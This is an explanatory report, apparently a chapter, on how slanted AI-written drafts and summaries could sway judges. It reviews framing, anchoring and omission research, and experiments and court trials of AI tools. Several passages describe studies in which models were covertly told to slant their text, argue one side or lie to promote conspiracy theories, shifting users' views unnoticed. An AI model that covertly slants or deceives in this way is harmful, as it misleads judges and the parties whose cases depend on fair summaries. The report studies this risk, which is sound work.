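A slanted draft that gets past its reviewer does harm only if it changes the decision. Badly slanted summaries changed what shoppers bought, but judges have legal training and usually have to give reasons. Even so, judges in experiments have ruled differently on cases that arguably should have come out the same. Most of this research predates AI drafting, and the best-tested effects come from describing outcomes as gains or losses and from mentioning irrelevant numbers. A slanted draft would influence decisions mainly by leaving things out, and the most direct test of that used ordinary people predicting a jury's verdict.

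### Four ways to tilt a case

The word "framing" covers several techniques that can work quite differently. In the appeal by Reyes, the warehouse worker who lost her job, they might look like this:

| Technique | Version that helps Reyes | Version that helps the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | "Reyes will lose her benefits if the appeal fails" | "Reyes will gain benefits if the appeal succeeds" |
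| Emotive wording | "The warehouse threw her out" | "The warehouse let her go" |
| Order | The supervisor's doubt, then the phone bill | The phone bill, then the supervisor's doubt |
| Missing information | No mention of the March warning | No mention of the phone bill |

Slant in a draft would probably come mostly from missing information, because a reviewer can spot and change a phrase like "threw her out" much more easily than notice an omitted fact. Order is also hard to object to, since every draft has to put something first. The effect of gain and loss wording has the most evidence from judges, but a writer can't use it much in a dispute like this one, where everyone knows that Reyes either gets benefits or doesn't.

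### Gains and losses

In the best-known test of gain and loss wording, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

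Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), tested a legal version of the framing problem on 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges imagined settlement talks in a $200,000 copyright case. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and each side would spend $50,000 on lawyers if the case went to trial. Half the judges advised a plaintiff who could accept $60,000, and the other half advised a defendant who could settle by paying $140,000.

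> plaintiff's expected gain from a trial = 50% × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000
>
> defendant's expected cost of a trial = 50% × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000

Either settlement was $10,000 better than a trial. Yet the judges were more likely to recommend settling to the plaintiff, for whom it was a certain gain, than to the defendant, for whom it was a certain loss. The effect was smaller among the judges than among other people who had considered similar problems.

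The two versions also differed in which party the judge was advising, so sympathy for plaintiffs or defendants could have affected the results. Gilliland and Dunn (2008), in *Decision making in civil disputes*, separated role from frame by testing every combination of the two in a simulated dispute. People with a positive frame were more willing to settle whichever side they were on, so framing seems to have its own effect, at least on litigants.

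The largest set of experiments on judges is by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*. They gave short written cases to 1,186 judges at training conferences. Each judge saw only one of two versions. Five of their eight experiments went like this:

| Question | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Is a consultant's new salary unfair? (40 judges) | 5% raise with 12% inflation: 0% said yes | 7% cut with no inflation: 45% said yes |
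| Can a party cancel a sale that rested on a shared mistake? (49 judges) | Seller took $1 for a video game worth $38,000: 41% said yes | Buyer paid $38,000 for a game worth $1: 82% said yes |
| Did a college discriminate by age? (143 judges) | It did not hire an applicant: 14% said yes | It dismissed an employee: 30% said yes |
| What does a hospital owe a man for blindness? (190 judges) | Its mistake stopped him regaining his sight: median $1.5 million | Its mistake cost him his sight: median $2.5 million |
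| What does a contractor owe for abandoning a job? (245 judges) | He left to earn $1,000 more: average $10,400 | He left to avoid losing $1,000: average $8,000 |

The contractor did the same damage to his customer whatever his reason for leaving, so the awards should have been equal. The difference between the awards is the weakest of the five and could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Most of these pairs change the facts of the case as well as the wording. Rewording a draft can't turn an applicant into an employee or a buyer into a seller, and judges may have had reasons to treat these parties differently. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge, for example, that some judges might have suspected fraud when a seller put a worthless game among expensive ones. The experiments are good evidence that judges care more about losses than missed gains, but much weaker evidence that a draft's wording can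 influence their decisions in this way.

The salary case is closer to what a draft could do. A writer could truthfully report that the consultant got a 5% raise, or that his pay lost about 6% of its purchasing power (1.05 ÷ 1.12 = 0.94). None of the 20 judges who read about the raise thought it unfair. Some might have if they had read about purchasing power first, but the experiment didn't test that.

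An earlier study by the same research team asked 38 administrative law judges in New York City, who rule on disputes within government agencies, about a landlord's payment system. Each judge read one of two versions that differed in little except wording. The system was called unfair by 47% of the judges when tenants paid a $50 surcharge for using a credit card, but by only 5% when tenants got a $50 discount for paying in cash. The difference is large, but it rests on about 19 judges per version, and they gave an opinion about fairness instead of a legal ruling.

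In the classic experiment on jury instructions about damages, McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer asked some people how much money would make them whole after an injury, and others how much they would have demanded beforehand to let the defendant injure them in the same way. The second group named far larger sums, as Rachlinski and Wistrich recount.

The two questions differ in meaning, so a sensible person could answer them differently. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about summaries of the evidence, but it is relevant to drafts that tell the judge or jury what question to answer. Merlin made this kind of choice about the question when it adopted the plaintiffs' legal standard in Rodriguez's voting-rights test.

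### Numbers that pull an estimate

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they encountered earlier, even an irrelevant one. It doesn't depend on wording, so it is separate from framing, although Guthrie and colleagues tested both in the same study.

*Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) reports the damages that judges set after reading about a man who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. The 66 judges who only set damages awarded an average of $1,249,000. Another 50 first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. All but two of the judges who ruled on the motion rejected it, since the injuries were obviously worth more. But this group's average award was $882,000, 29% less than the first group's.

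An anchor can also push awards up. In a later experiment, 37 judges heard that an injured teacher wanted a lot of money, and 38 heard that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks. Judges are not supposed to consider such demands at trial, but the median award was $1 million in the second group, compared with $700,000 in the first. The average was $2.21 million, compared with $808,000.

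Mock jurors react similarly. In one study that Guthrie describes, they awarded just over $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 when the request was $500,000 in the same case. Actual jurors may be harder to lead. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, a study of deliberations in real civil trials, found that jurors wanted figures from the lawyers but were critical of the ones they got.

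An AI summary that opened with the $10 million demand could plausibly raise an award, and so could a draft ruling that proposed a figure. Adding the other side's number may not solve the problem. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers write that decision-makers tend to focus on one of the anchors. They are more hopeful about well-designed limits such as sentencing guidelines. The evidence for anchoring is strong, but anchoring matters mainly for damages and sentences, and the referee in Reyes's appeal has no amount to estimate.

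### Sympathetic defendants and loaded words

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether a defendant's character affects judges when it has no bearing on the law. They asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. The defendant, a military leader, had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether convicting him required proof that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. They had an hour and could read the trial judgment, the agreed facts, the statute, an earlier appeal ruling and briefs from both sides.

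Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. The others read about Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the earlier ruling, which supported the conviction for some judges and undermined it for others. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

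Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran it again with GPT-4o. The differences they report between the groups imply that each group upheld the conviction this often:

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Undermines conviction | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |
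| Undermines conviction | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |

Overall, 93% of the judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant and 56% upheld that of the sympathetic one. This is a large effect, but sympathy made almost no difference when the precedent undermined the conviction.

The 40% in that row is also less reliable than it appears. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, so they probably chose the wrong option by mistake. The reported rates imply that only eight judges voted to reverse, six of them in the 40% group of about ten. Since only two reversal votes came from outside that group, at least one of the three mistakes must be in it. If all three were, about 70% of the judges in the group meant to uphold the conviction. Sympathy might still have affected their decisions, but much less than the 40% suggests.

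None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations, so if it influenced them, nobody could have told from their reasons. An appeals court would have the same difficulty with a judge swayed by a slanted summary.

The experiment is also relevant to invented cases, which give the judge a false precedent. Changing the precedent did not move these judges in the expected direction. They upheld the conviction 65% of the time when the precedent supported it and 86% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that a fake precedent may have less influence than lawyers fear, at least when the judge doesn't have to follow it. The invented *Tolland* decision would be more dangerous, because the referee would think it came from the state's highest court and bound her.

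Horvat and Vuković differ in what they did, not just in how someone described them, so the experiment is more like choosing which facts to include than choosing adjectives. Judges may also be more open to sympathy in some cases than in others. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Wistrich and colleagues, concludes that feelings about the parties can influence judges when the law is unclear, the facts are in dispute or the judge has wide discretion.

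The famous experiment on loaded words concerns memory. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, using a milder verb for some students. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour for "smashed" and 32 for "contacted". In a second experiment, they asked 150 students a week after the film whether they had seen broken glass. There hadn't been any, but 16 of the 50 who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who hadn't been asked about speed.

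These students reported what they had seen and didn't reach a verdict. A judge who reads a draft usually hasn't seen the event, so the verb can't distort her memory of it. It could distort her memory of the testimony if she reads the draft some weeks after the hearing. A more direct risk is that she assumes the witness used the draft's verb.

### Why a model that ignores sympathy can still write a slanted draft

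GPT-4o did not favour the sympathetic defendant, and it followed precedent much more than the judges did. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times, which shows how consistent one model is but isn't the same as asking 100 independent judges. They report that tests with many other models largely confirmed the result.

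They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Telling it that sympathy influences real judges did not make sympathy affect its decisions, but it did reduce the effect of precedent. When they asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version, so it also failed to predict that sympathy would affect others. That is a weakness in a tool that someone might use to check drafts for wording that could sway a judge.

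Other irrelevant details do affect models. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five newer models an employment discrimination case and changed only the company's prestige. The models awarded the employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the company was prestigious as when it was ordinary. They also rated a student's moral character higher if a classmate had broken her iPad. Liu averaged only ten runs per prompt, and a model might reasonably have inferred that a prestigious company could pay more. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that models read neutrally because one of them ignored a general's remorse.

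A model that decides an appeal neutrally can still write a slanted summary, because the two tasks require different choices. In the appeal, GPT-4o had one legal question to answer, and the defendant's remorse was irrelevant to it. To summarise the same case for a judge, it would have to choose among hundreds of facts, put some of them first and decide how firmly to state each one, and the law on aiding war crimes doesn't settle any of those choices.

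A model could ignore Horvat's reconciliation work when deciding the appeal and still mention it in a summary, since it is part of the agreed facts. The judge who reads that summary may be influenced by it. The model could instead leave the work out because it is irrelevant to guilt, but that would be unfair to Horvat if the judge also had to sentence him. In Reyes's appeal, her son's emergency is both moving and legally important, because it gives her a good reason for the absence. A model that treated personal hardship as a distraction might leave out the hospital form.

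GPT-4o has shown this split between reading and writing, since it was among the models that often overstated scientific findings in summaries. In the war-crimes experiment, the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words and the precedents 37,000, too much for it to read together, so it worked from its own summaries of both. Posner and Saran note that the summaries might have left out details that matter for a full legal analysis. The details about the defendant's character were in other documents, which GPT-4o read in full, so its indifference to sympathy is no evidence of how even-handed its summaries were.

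Following precedent closely can also be a weakness. If a party's brief cites an invented case, a model that follows precedent more faithfully than judges do may base its draft ruling on that case. The draft would then repeat the brief's confident error as the court's own statement.

### The order of the evidence

Of the effects tested, order effects are the least relevant to judges, because most of the research uses mock jurors who hear or read evidence piece by piece. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that important evidence influenced mock jurors' verdicts more when it came late in the trial than early, apparently because they remembered it better.

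A judge can turn back to the first page of a draft, so an effect that depends on memory should be weaker for her. Order might still matter in other ways. If the first paragraph presents Reyes as a worker with a record of absences, the referee may read the phone bill as an excuse. Other studies of persuasion have found that what comes first has more influence, so it isn't clear where a writer who wanted to play down the phone bill should put it. That makes order a less reliable way to slant a draft than leaving the phone bill out.

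### Missing evidence

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) ran the experiment that most closely resembles reading a summary with omissions. People read the background to a legal dispute, followed by one side's arguments or both sides', and predicted what a jury would decide. Those who read one side knew that the other side's arguments were missing and could have guessed many of them. Their predictions still favoured the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. This bias shrank but did not disappear when people first assessed the strength of the missing side.

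A slanted summary could mislead more than this, because it gives no sign that anything is missing. On the other hand, the participants were not judges, who spend their careers hearing both sides. A good referee would ask what Reyes said about the last absence. The experiment suggests that asking would help, but that looking up the answer would help more than imagining it.

Some experiments on judges can serve as indirect evidence. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested whether judges can ignore evidence that the law excludes. They gave judges a dispute in which a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Some of the judges also learned of a tape on which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit.

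Two thirds of the judges who heard about the tape ruled that it was confidential, which meant they had to disregard it. Of those 24 judges, 29.2% then ruled for the consultant, compared with 55.6% of the 45 judges who had never heard of it. Guthrie treats this as a failure to ignore the tape. It also shows how much difference one missing fact can make, because the judges who never heard about the tape were in the same position as a judge whose summary leaves it out. Leaving out a fact that judges are free to use would presumably matter even more.

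Landsman and Rakos found something similar in the case of a man who said an exploding petrol can had burned him. In the basic version, no judge held the manufacturer liable. When judges also learned of a recall letter that another judge had excluded, 25% did. Among jurors, the share rose from 8.8% to 27.3%, so on this test judges were no better than jurors at disregarding the letter.

These results weaken the case for warning judges that a summary may be one-sided and trusting them to allow for it. The tape in the film case seems to have influenced the judges even though they had ruled that it didn't count. But judges do sometimes put evidence aside. In criminal cases, Guthrie and his co-authors found no effect from evidence that the police had obtained in an illegal search or from an inadmissible confession.

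### Do the results apply to real courts?

The cases in most of these experiments take a few minutes to read, while a real trial can last weeks. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that a real case would involve much more information, which could dilute the effect of any one phrase or fact. But this objection is weakest when a judge relies on a two-page AI summary of a long record, because the judge then has about as much information as the judges in the experiments.

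The judges in the experiments also had nothing at stake. A judge about to send someone to prison may think harder than one filling in a questionnaire at a conference. That would reduce the effects in serious trials, but perhaps not in benefits appeals, where a referee with a full list of cases may have little more time than those judges had.

In a real case, opposing lawyers also challenge each other's wording and supply what the other side left out. But Spamann and Klöhn's judges had briefs from both sides, and sympathy still seemed to matter, though the result is fragile. Lawyers can't challenge a summary that the judge reads in private, and someone like Reyes may not have a lawyer.

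The most serious objection is that some of the effects may be small or unreliable. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite reviews in which the average framing effect was small to moderate. They also mention critics who think researchers have exaggerated loss aversion, and who reduced it with better instructions and practice. In some experiments, people deciding for others, as judges always do, showed less of it. However, arbitrators who read the video-game case responded much as the judges had, which supports the results.

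Published experiments may also make judges look worse than they are. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of research on judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) say that the field probably focuses too much on judges' failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases are decided wrongly because of politics, prejudice or other misjudgement.

Evidence from working courts is scarce, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It finds that the software has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override it. This is reassuring only up to a point, since a judge can reject an explicit recommendation such as a risk score, but she can't weigh evidence left out of the summary she reads.

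Even a reliable effect would change only some outcomes. Researchers usually choose cases that could go either way, because framing can't make a difference if every judge agrees. A rough estimate therefore needs two numbers:

> outcomes changed by slant = share of cases that are close × shift in the close cases

In the age discrimination experiment, the shift was about 15 percentage points. If a slanted draft had an effect of that size on close appeals, and one appeal in five was close, it would change the result in about 3 of every 100 appeals with such a draft. The share of close cases is a guess, and omissions complicate the estimate, because leaving out a decisive fact can make a one-sided case look close or a close case look one-sided. Reyes's appeal looks easy to refuse without the phone bill and the hospital form, but the referee might find it easy to grant if she had them.

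## How far AI-written text moves the people who decide

On average, people who chat or write with a slanted AI model shift towards its side, often without noticing the slant. The shift is tiny when the slanted text is brief and rare, and larger when people have to engage with it, as a judge does with a draft. In trials of AI tools for legal work, most tools saved time, and one made reviewers clearly more accurate. But those trials either tested tasks that leave little room for slant or used measures that wouldn't detect it.

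### Talking to a model that takes sides

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with an AI model before giving an opinion. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. They chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and about four in five participants began by asking what the topic was.

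On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less favourable. When the model leaned the same way as the person's party, it often had no extra effect, perhaps because those people had little room to move further in that direction.

In a second task, each person played a mayor dividing a budget among four public services and got the model's feedback on a first proposal. Democrats advised by the conservative model then moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare to veterans' services and public safety. Republicans advised by the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction.

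Nearly half the participants in the budget task asked the model for its opinion, so its influence came partly from open advice, which is more like a proposed ruling than a summary. The conservative model emphasised security more and the liberal one emphasised fairness more, but neither used noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral model. This fits the idea that emphasis alone can sway people, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of emphasis from that of advice.

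The neutral model also changed minds, making both Democrats and Republicans more favourable towards topics that liberals usually support. A referee may likewise change her mind because she learned something from a fair draft. To measure the effect of slant, researchers therefore need to compare readers' opinions after a slanted draft with opinions after a neutral one, not with the readers' first impressions.

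About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised its bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them from being swayed. The groups were small, and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't, so noticing could still help a little.

### Writing alongside a slanted model

A referee who edits an AI system's draft is writing with the system as well as reading its text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how this affects people. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to argue one side.

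People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue the assistant's side in their sentences. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers were the most affected. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided.

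Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose own view matched it, only 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. If judges are similar, they are least likely to notice slant in a draft that fits their first impression of a case.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, found a similar effect on more divisive topics. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

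Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and this had less effect than seeing them as suggestions while typing. If the difference carries over to courts, an assistant that completes a referee's sentences could influence her more than a memo with the same slant. A full draft ruling might fall in between, since she gets it all at once but then edits it.

### Warnings, labels and corrections

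Warning judges that a draft may be slanted might not protect them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such a warning in their second experiment, in which 1,097 people wrote about one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier. They told some people before writing that the AI assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in people's opinions.

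A label that only identifies the text as AI-written may not help either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policy. The messages were as persuasive when labeled as AI-written as when credited to a human expert, although most people believed the labels. A court rule requiring clerks to mark AI drafts may be useful for other reasons, but it probably won't make readers much more resistant to slant.

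Corrections of false claims have worked better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. When the model argued for the theory and was free to lie, people came to believe it more, but a later correction reversed the effect.

These results suggest that once someone finds a confident error, its harm may be easier to undo than the harm from slant. If the referee learns that *Tolland v. Brackwater Freight* doesn't exist, she can stop relying on it, but if she learns only that the summary leans towards the warehouse, she still doesn't know about the phone bill. However, the two sets of experiments used different topics and methods, and nobody seems to have tested a correction that supplies the facts a slanted text left out.

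Costello and colleagues also found that the model became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when they told it to use only accurate information. This is some of the most direct evidence that falsehood can persuade people more than selective truth. But conspiracy theories usually have few facts to support them, while both sides in a close lawsuit have plenty. A ban on false statements would protect Reyes much less, since the slanted summary of her appeal contains none.

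### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyone in these experiments had to engage with the AI text. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a custom-built chatbot to use for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

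After eight weeks with a slanted chatbot, users' support for a $1,500 monthly basic income had shifted by about 1 percentage point in the direction of the slant, which could be due to chance. A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a small effect. Another group used an unslanted chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted their support by 21 points.

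The covert version was weak partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short. In a typical conversation where the topic came up, the sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

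Neither limit applies to a court draft, which is entirely about the case and which the judge has to read. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. Before the covert arguments began, they paid the users to discuss social media with the chatbot. Hidden instructions made it present social media more favourably to some users, while it weighed the pros and cons for the others. This slant was covert too, but everyone discussed the topic, and the effect was about five times as large as the eight-week campaign's. Some of it remained three weeks later.

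The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally differ from one another:

| Experiment | How people met the slanted text | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert argument, including users who never saw any | 0.03 |
| Velez and colleagues | The same, estimated for users who saw it at least once | 0.07 |
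| Velez and colleagues | A covert slant on a topic they were asked to discuss | 0.17 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing a post with a slanted assistant | 0.19–0.22 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The amount of information may explain much of the open conversation's effect. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the people they competed against, including professional canvassers and championship debaters. But coached experts could match an AI system when it was limited to a person's speed and message length.

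Conversations differ from memos, but this suggests that a one-sided AI memo might be no more persuasive than one of the same length by a skilled clerk. But an AI system can produce 20 pages of accurate detail for one side in a few minutes, which a clerk can't do.

### Is an opinion on policy like a decision in a case?

These experiments probably overstate how much slant would sway a judge. The participants had no legal training, didn't have to give reasons that another court could review, and lost nothing if they were wrong. A judge can also open the record or read the other side's brief. And the researchers told their models to take a side, while slant in a court's drafting tool would more often be accidental and perhaps weaker.

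In other ways, the political experiments may understate the effect. Many Americans already have views on social media or the death penalty and know arguments that the AI system didn't mention. The referee in Reyes's appeal has no earlier opinion about whether Reyes called the warehouse. If she relies on the draft, everything she knows about the call comes from it. The closest match among the experiments is Fisher and colleagues' test of obscure topics, where the effect was much the same among people who had known nothing about the topic beforehand.

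A referee may also sign her decision within minutes of reading the draft, before its influence can fade. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on users who had an opening for a covert conversation in the day before the final survey and received the argument. That was about twice the average for the whole eight weeks. The users with an opening that day weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

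The biggest difference is that a single fact can settle a legal question. The phone bill comes close to settling whether Reyes gave notice, but no single fact would settle whether basic income is a good idea. Experiments on policy opinions are therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of slanted wording and emphasis, but a poor guide to the effects of omitting a decisive fact.

The results allow a rough estimate of the effect of wording and emphasis. Suppose referees are evenly split on a close appeal and their leanings follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.17 standard deviations would then change the decision of about 7 referees in 100. If one appeal in five is close, as guessed earlier, slanted drafts would change the result of between one and two appeals in every 100, about half the estimate from the age discrimination experiment.

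### An AI assistant for debt cases

A tool that sometimes misleads people can still leave them better off. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed courtroom test so far, of an assistant built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, the largest trial court in the United States. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded. The cases came from debt buyers, which buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them.

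The court's existing process misses many errors. The court sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff, who spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, it should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old. In 10%, it should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the debt buyer should first have corrected its paperwork. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so they are rarely there to point out these errors.

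The assistant works through a checklist of legal requirements, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment and whether a sworn statement backs it up. For each one, it takes these steps:

1. It searches the filings for the most relevant pages.
2. An AI model picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. The software checks that each of them really appears in the filings and discards any that it can't find.
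4. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the quotations.

The third step makes it hard for an invented quotation to reach the reviewer. The model can still misread a real one.

Worledge and colleagues then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases to review, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant made the right decision on a requirement more often, by 5.3 percentage points, and were 25.9% faster. The reported rates make it possible to work out where the improvement came from, with 1,428 decisions in each group:

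| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| False alarms | about 145 | about 77 |

The assistant cut the number of mistakes by nearly half, but about nine tenths of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A false alarm holds up a debt buyer's valid claim, while a missed defect can make someone pay a debt that nobody has properly proved. So debt buyers got most of the benefit in this experiment, although debtors gained as well.

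The benefit could be different in the real court, where staff seem more likely to miss defects than to raise false alarms. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, though six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. Reviewers who rarely flag anything raise few false alarms, so the assistant would have to help mainly by finding defects. Even without the assistant, the students were stricter than the court, perhaps because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

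The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, unlike the physicians, who missed two thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted replies. The links to the filings probably helped, since a student could check a recommendation against the page it came from. The students still showed some automation bias.

The assistant alone would have been wrong about 100 times, and students using it were wrong about 91 times. If they caught more than half of its mistakes, they must also have overruled it about 40 times when it was right. Human review therefore improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

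### Why this trial says little about slant

Each requirement in the Los Angeles trial has a right answer, such as whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, and a slanted description can't do much to change that answer. In a fairness test, Worledge and colleagues changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender and found almost no difference in the assistant's accuracy. They think factual requirements probably leave less room for bias than open-ended questions would.

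The checklist also protects against some omissions. If the assistant finds no proof of the last payment, it should mark the requirement "not satisfied", which prompts the reviewer to look for it. A narrative summary could fail to mention the payment at all. AI checkers gained the same advantage by giving a separate verdict on each listed fact.

But a checklist can't reveal evidence that isn't in the record. When a debtor hasn't responded, the filings contain only the debt buyer's side, so even a faithful summary of them would be one-sided. If the debtor had already paid the original lender but kept the receipt at home, neither the assistant nor the court would have evidence of the payment.

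Reyes's appeal includes both kinds of question. Deciding whether she gave notice mostly means finding the phone bill, which an assistant like this one could help with. It takes judgement to decide whether she had a good reason for missing the shift, and the draft's wording could affect the answer. The Los Angeles results are good evidence for using AI on the first question but very little evidence about the second.

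### Summaries compared with highlighting

AI can also help readers without writing anything for them. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students three legal complaints and questions about each. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw the complaint with the important words highlighted by AI, some saw both, and some had no help.

Highlighting made the students about 30% faster, with no measurable loss of quality. The summary made no difference to speed or quality, and giving students both was less efficient than highlighting alone. The summary was only one sentence long, and the students had to find details in the complaint anyway, so a longer summary might have saved time.

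Readers of a highlighted document still see the original text. Highlighting can draw their attention to one side's facts, but it can't reword those facts or hide the rest of the page. In a parallel study by the same team, highlighting did not change how readers divided their time among the sections of a document.

The summaries were also slanted, although the researchers did not intend this as a test. One of them reads "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which presents the plaintiff's accusation as a fact. The researchers used only summaries that two lawyers had both rated ready to publish. Legal editors may assume that a summary of a complaint contains only allegations, but a judge who read the sentence in a longer draft might not.

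The students also had to say whether the plaintiff should win, partly to test whether AI help distorted their judgement. Nielsen and colleagues found no change in any of their measures of quality, which is mildly reassuring. But every student had the full complaint on the screen, and a complaint already presents the plaintiff's side, so the summary added little slant. With about 100 students in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Jakesch and colleagues found.

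Thomson Reuters supplied the AI model, and two of its employees were among the co-authors, though the contract guaranteed academic freedom. The model also predates today's chatbots, so the result is more useful as a comparison between two ways of helping a reader than as a measure of what current AI can do.

### AI for Pakistan's trial judges

The largest test with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary on JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

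Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate an increase of 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. Judges used the chatbot mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The training steered them towards tasks such as improving their own text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

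The 6.3% estimate is less secure than one from a direct comparison between randomly chosen judges. Pakistan's court records count cases by district, so the researchers had to compare districts with more and fewer trained users. More than three quarters of the judges were in the first group, so a district's exposure may reflect how many of its judges signed up as well as the random draw. This is less of a worry because the districts looked similar beforehand, but keen judges could have sped up their courts for other reasons.

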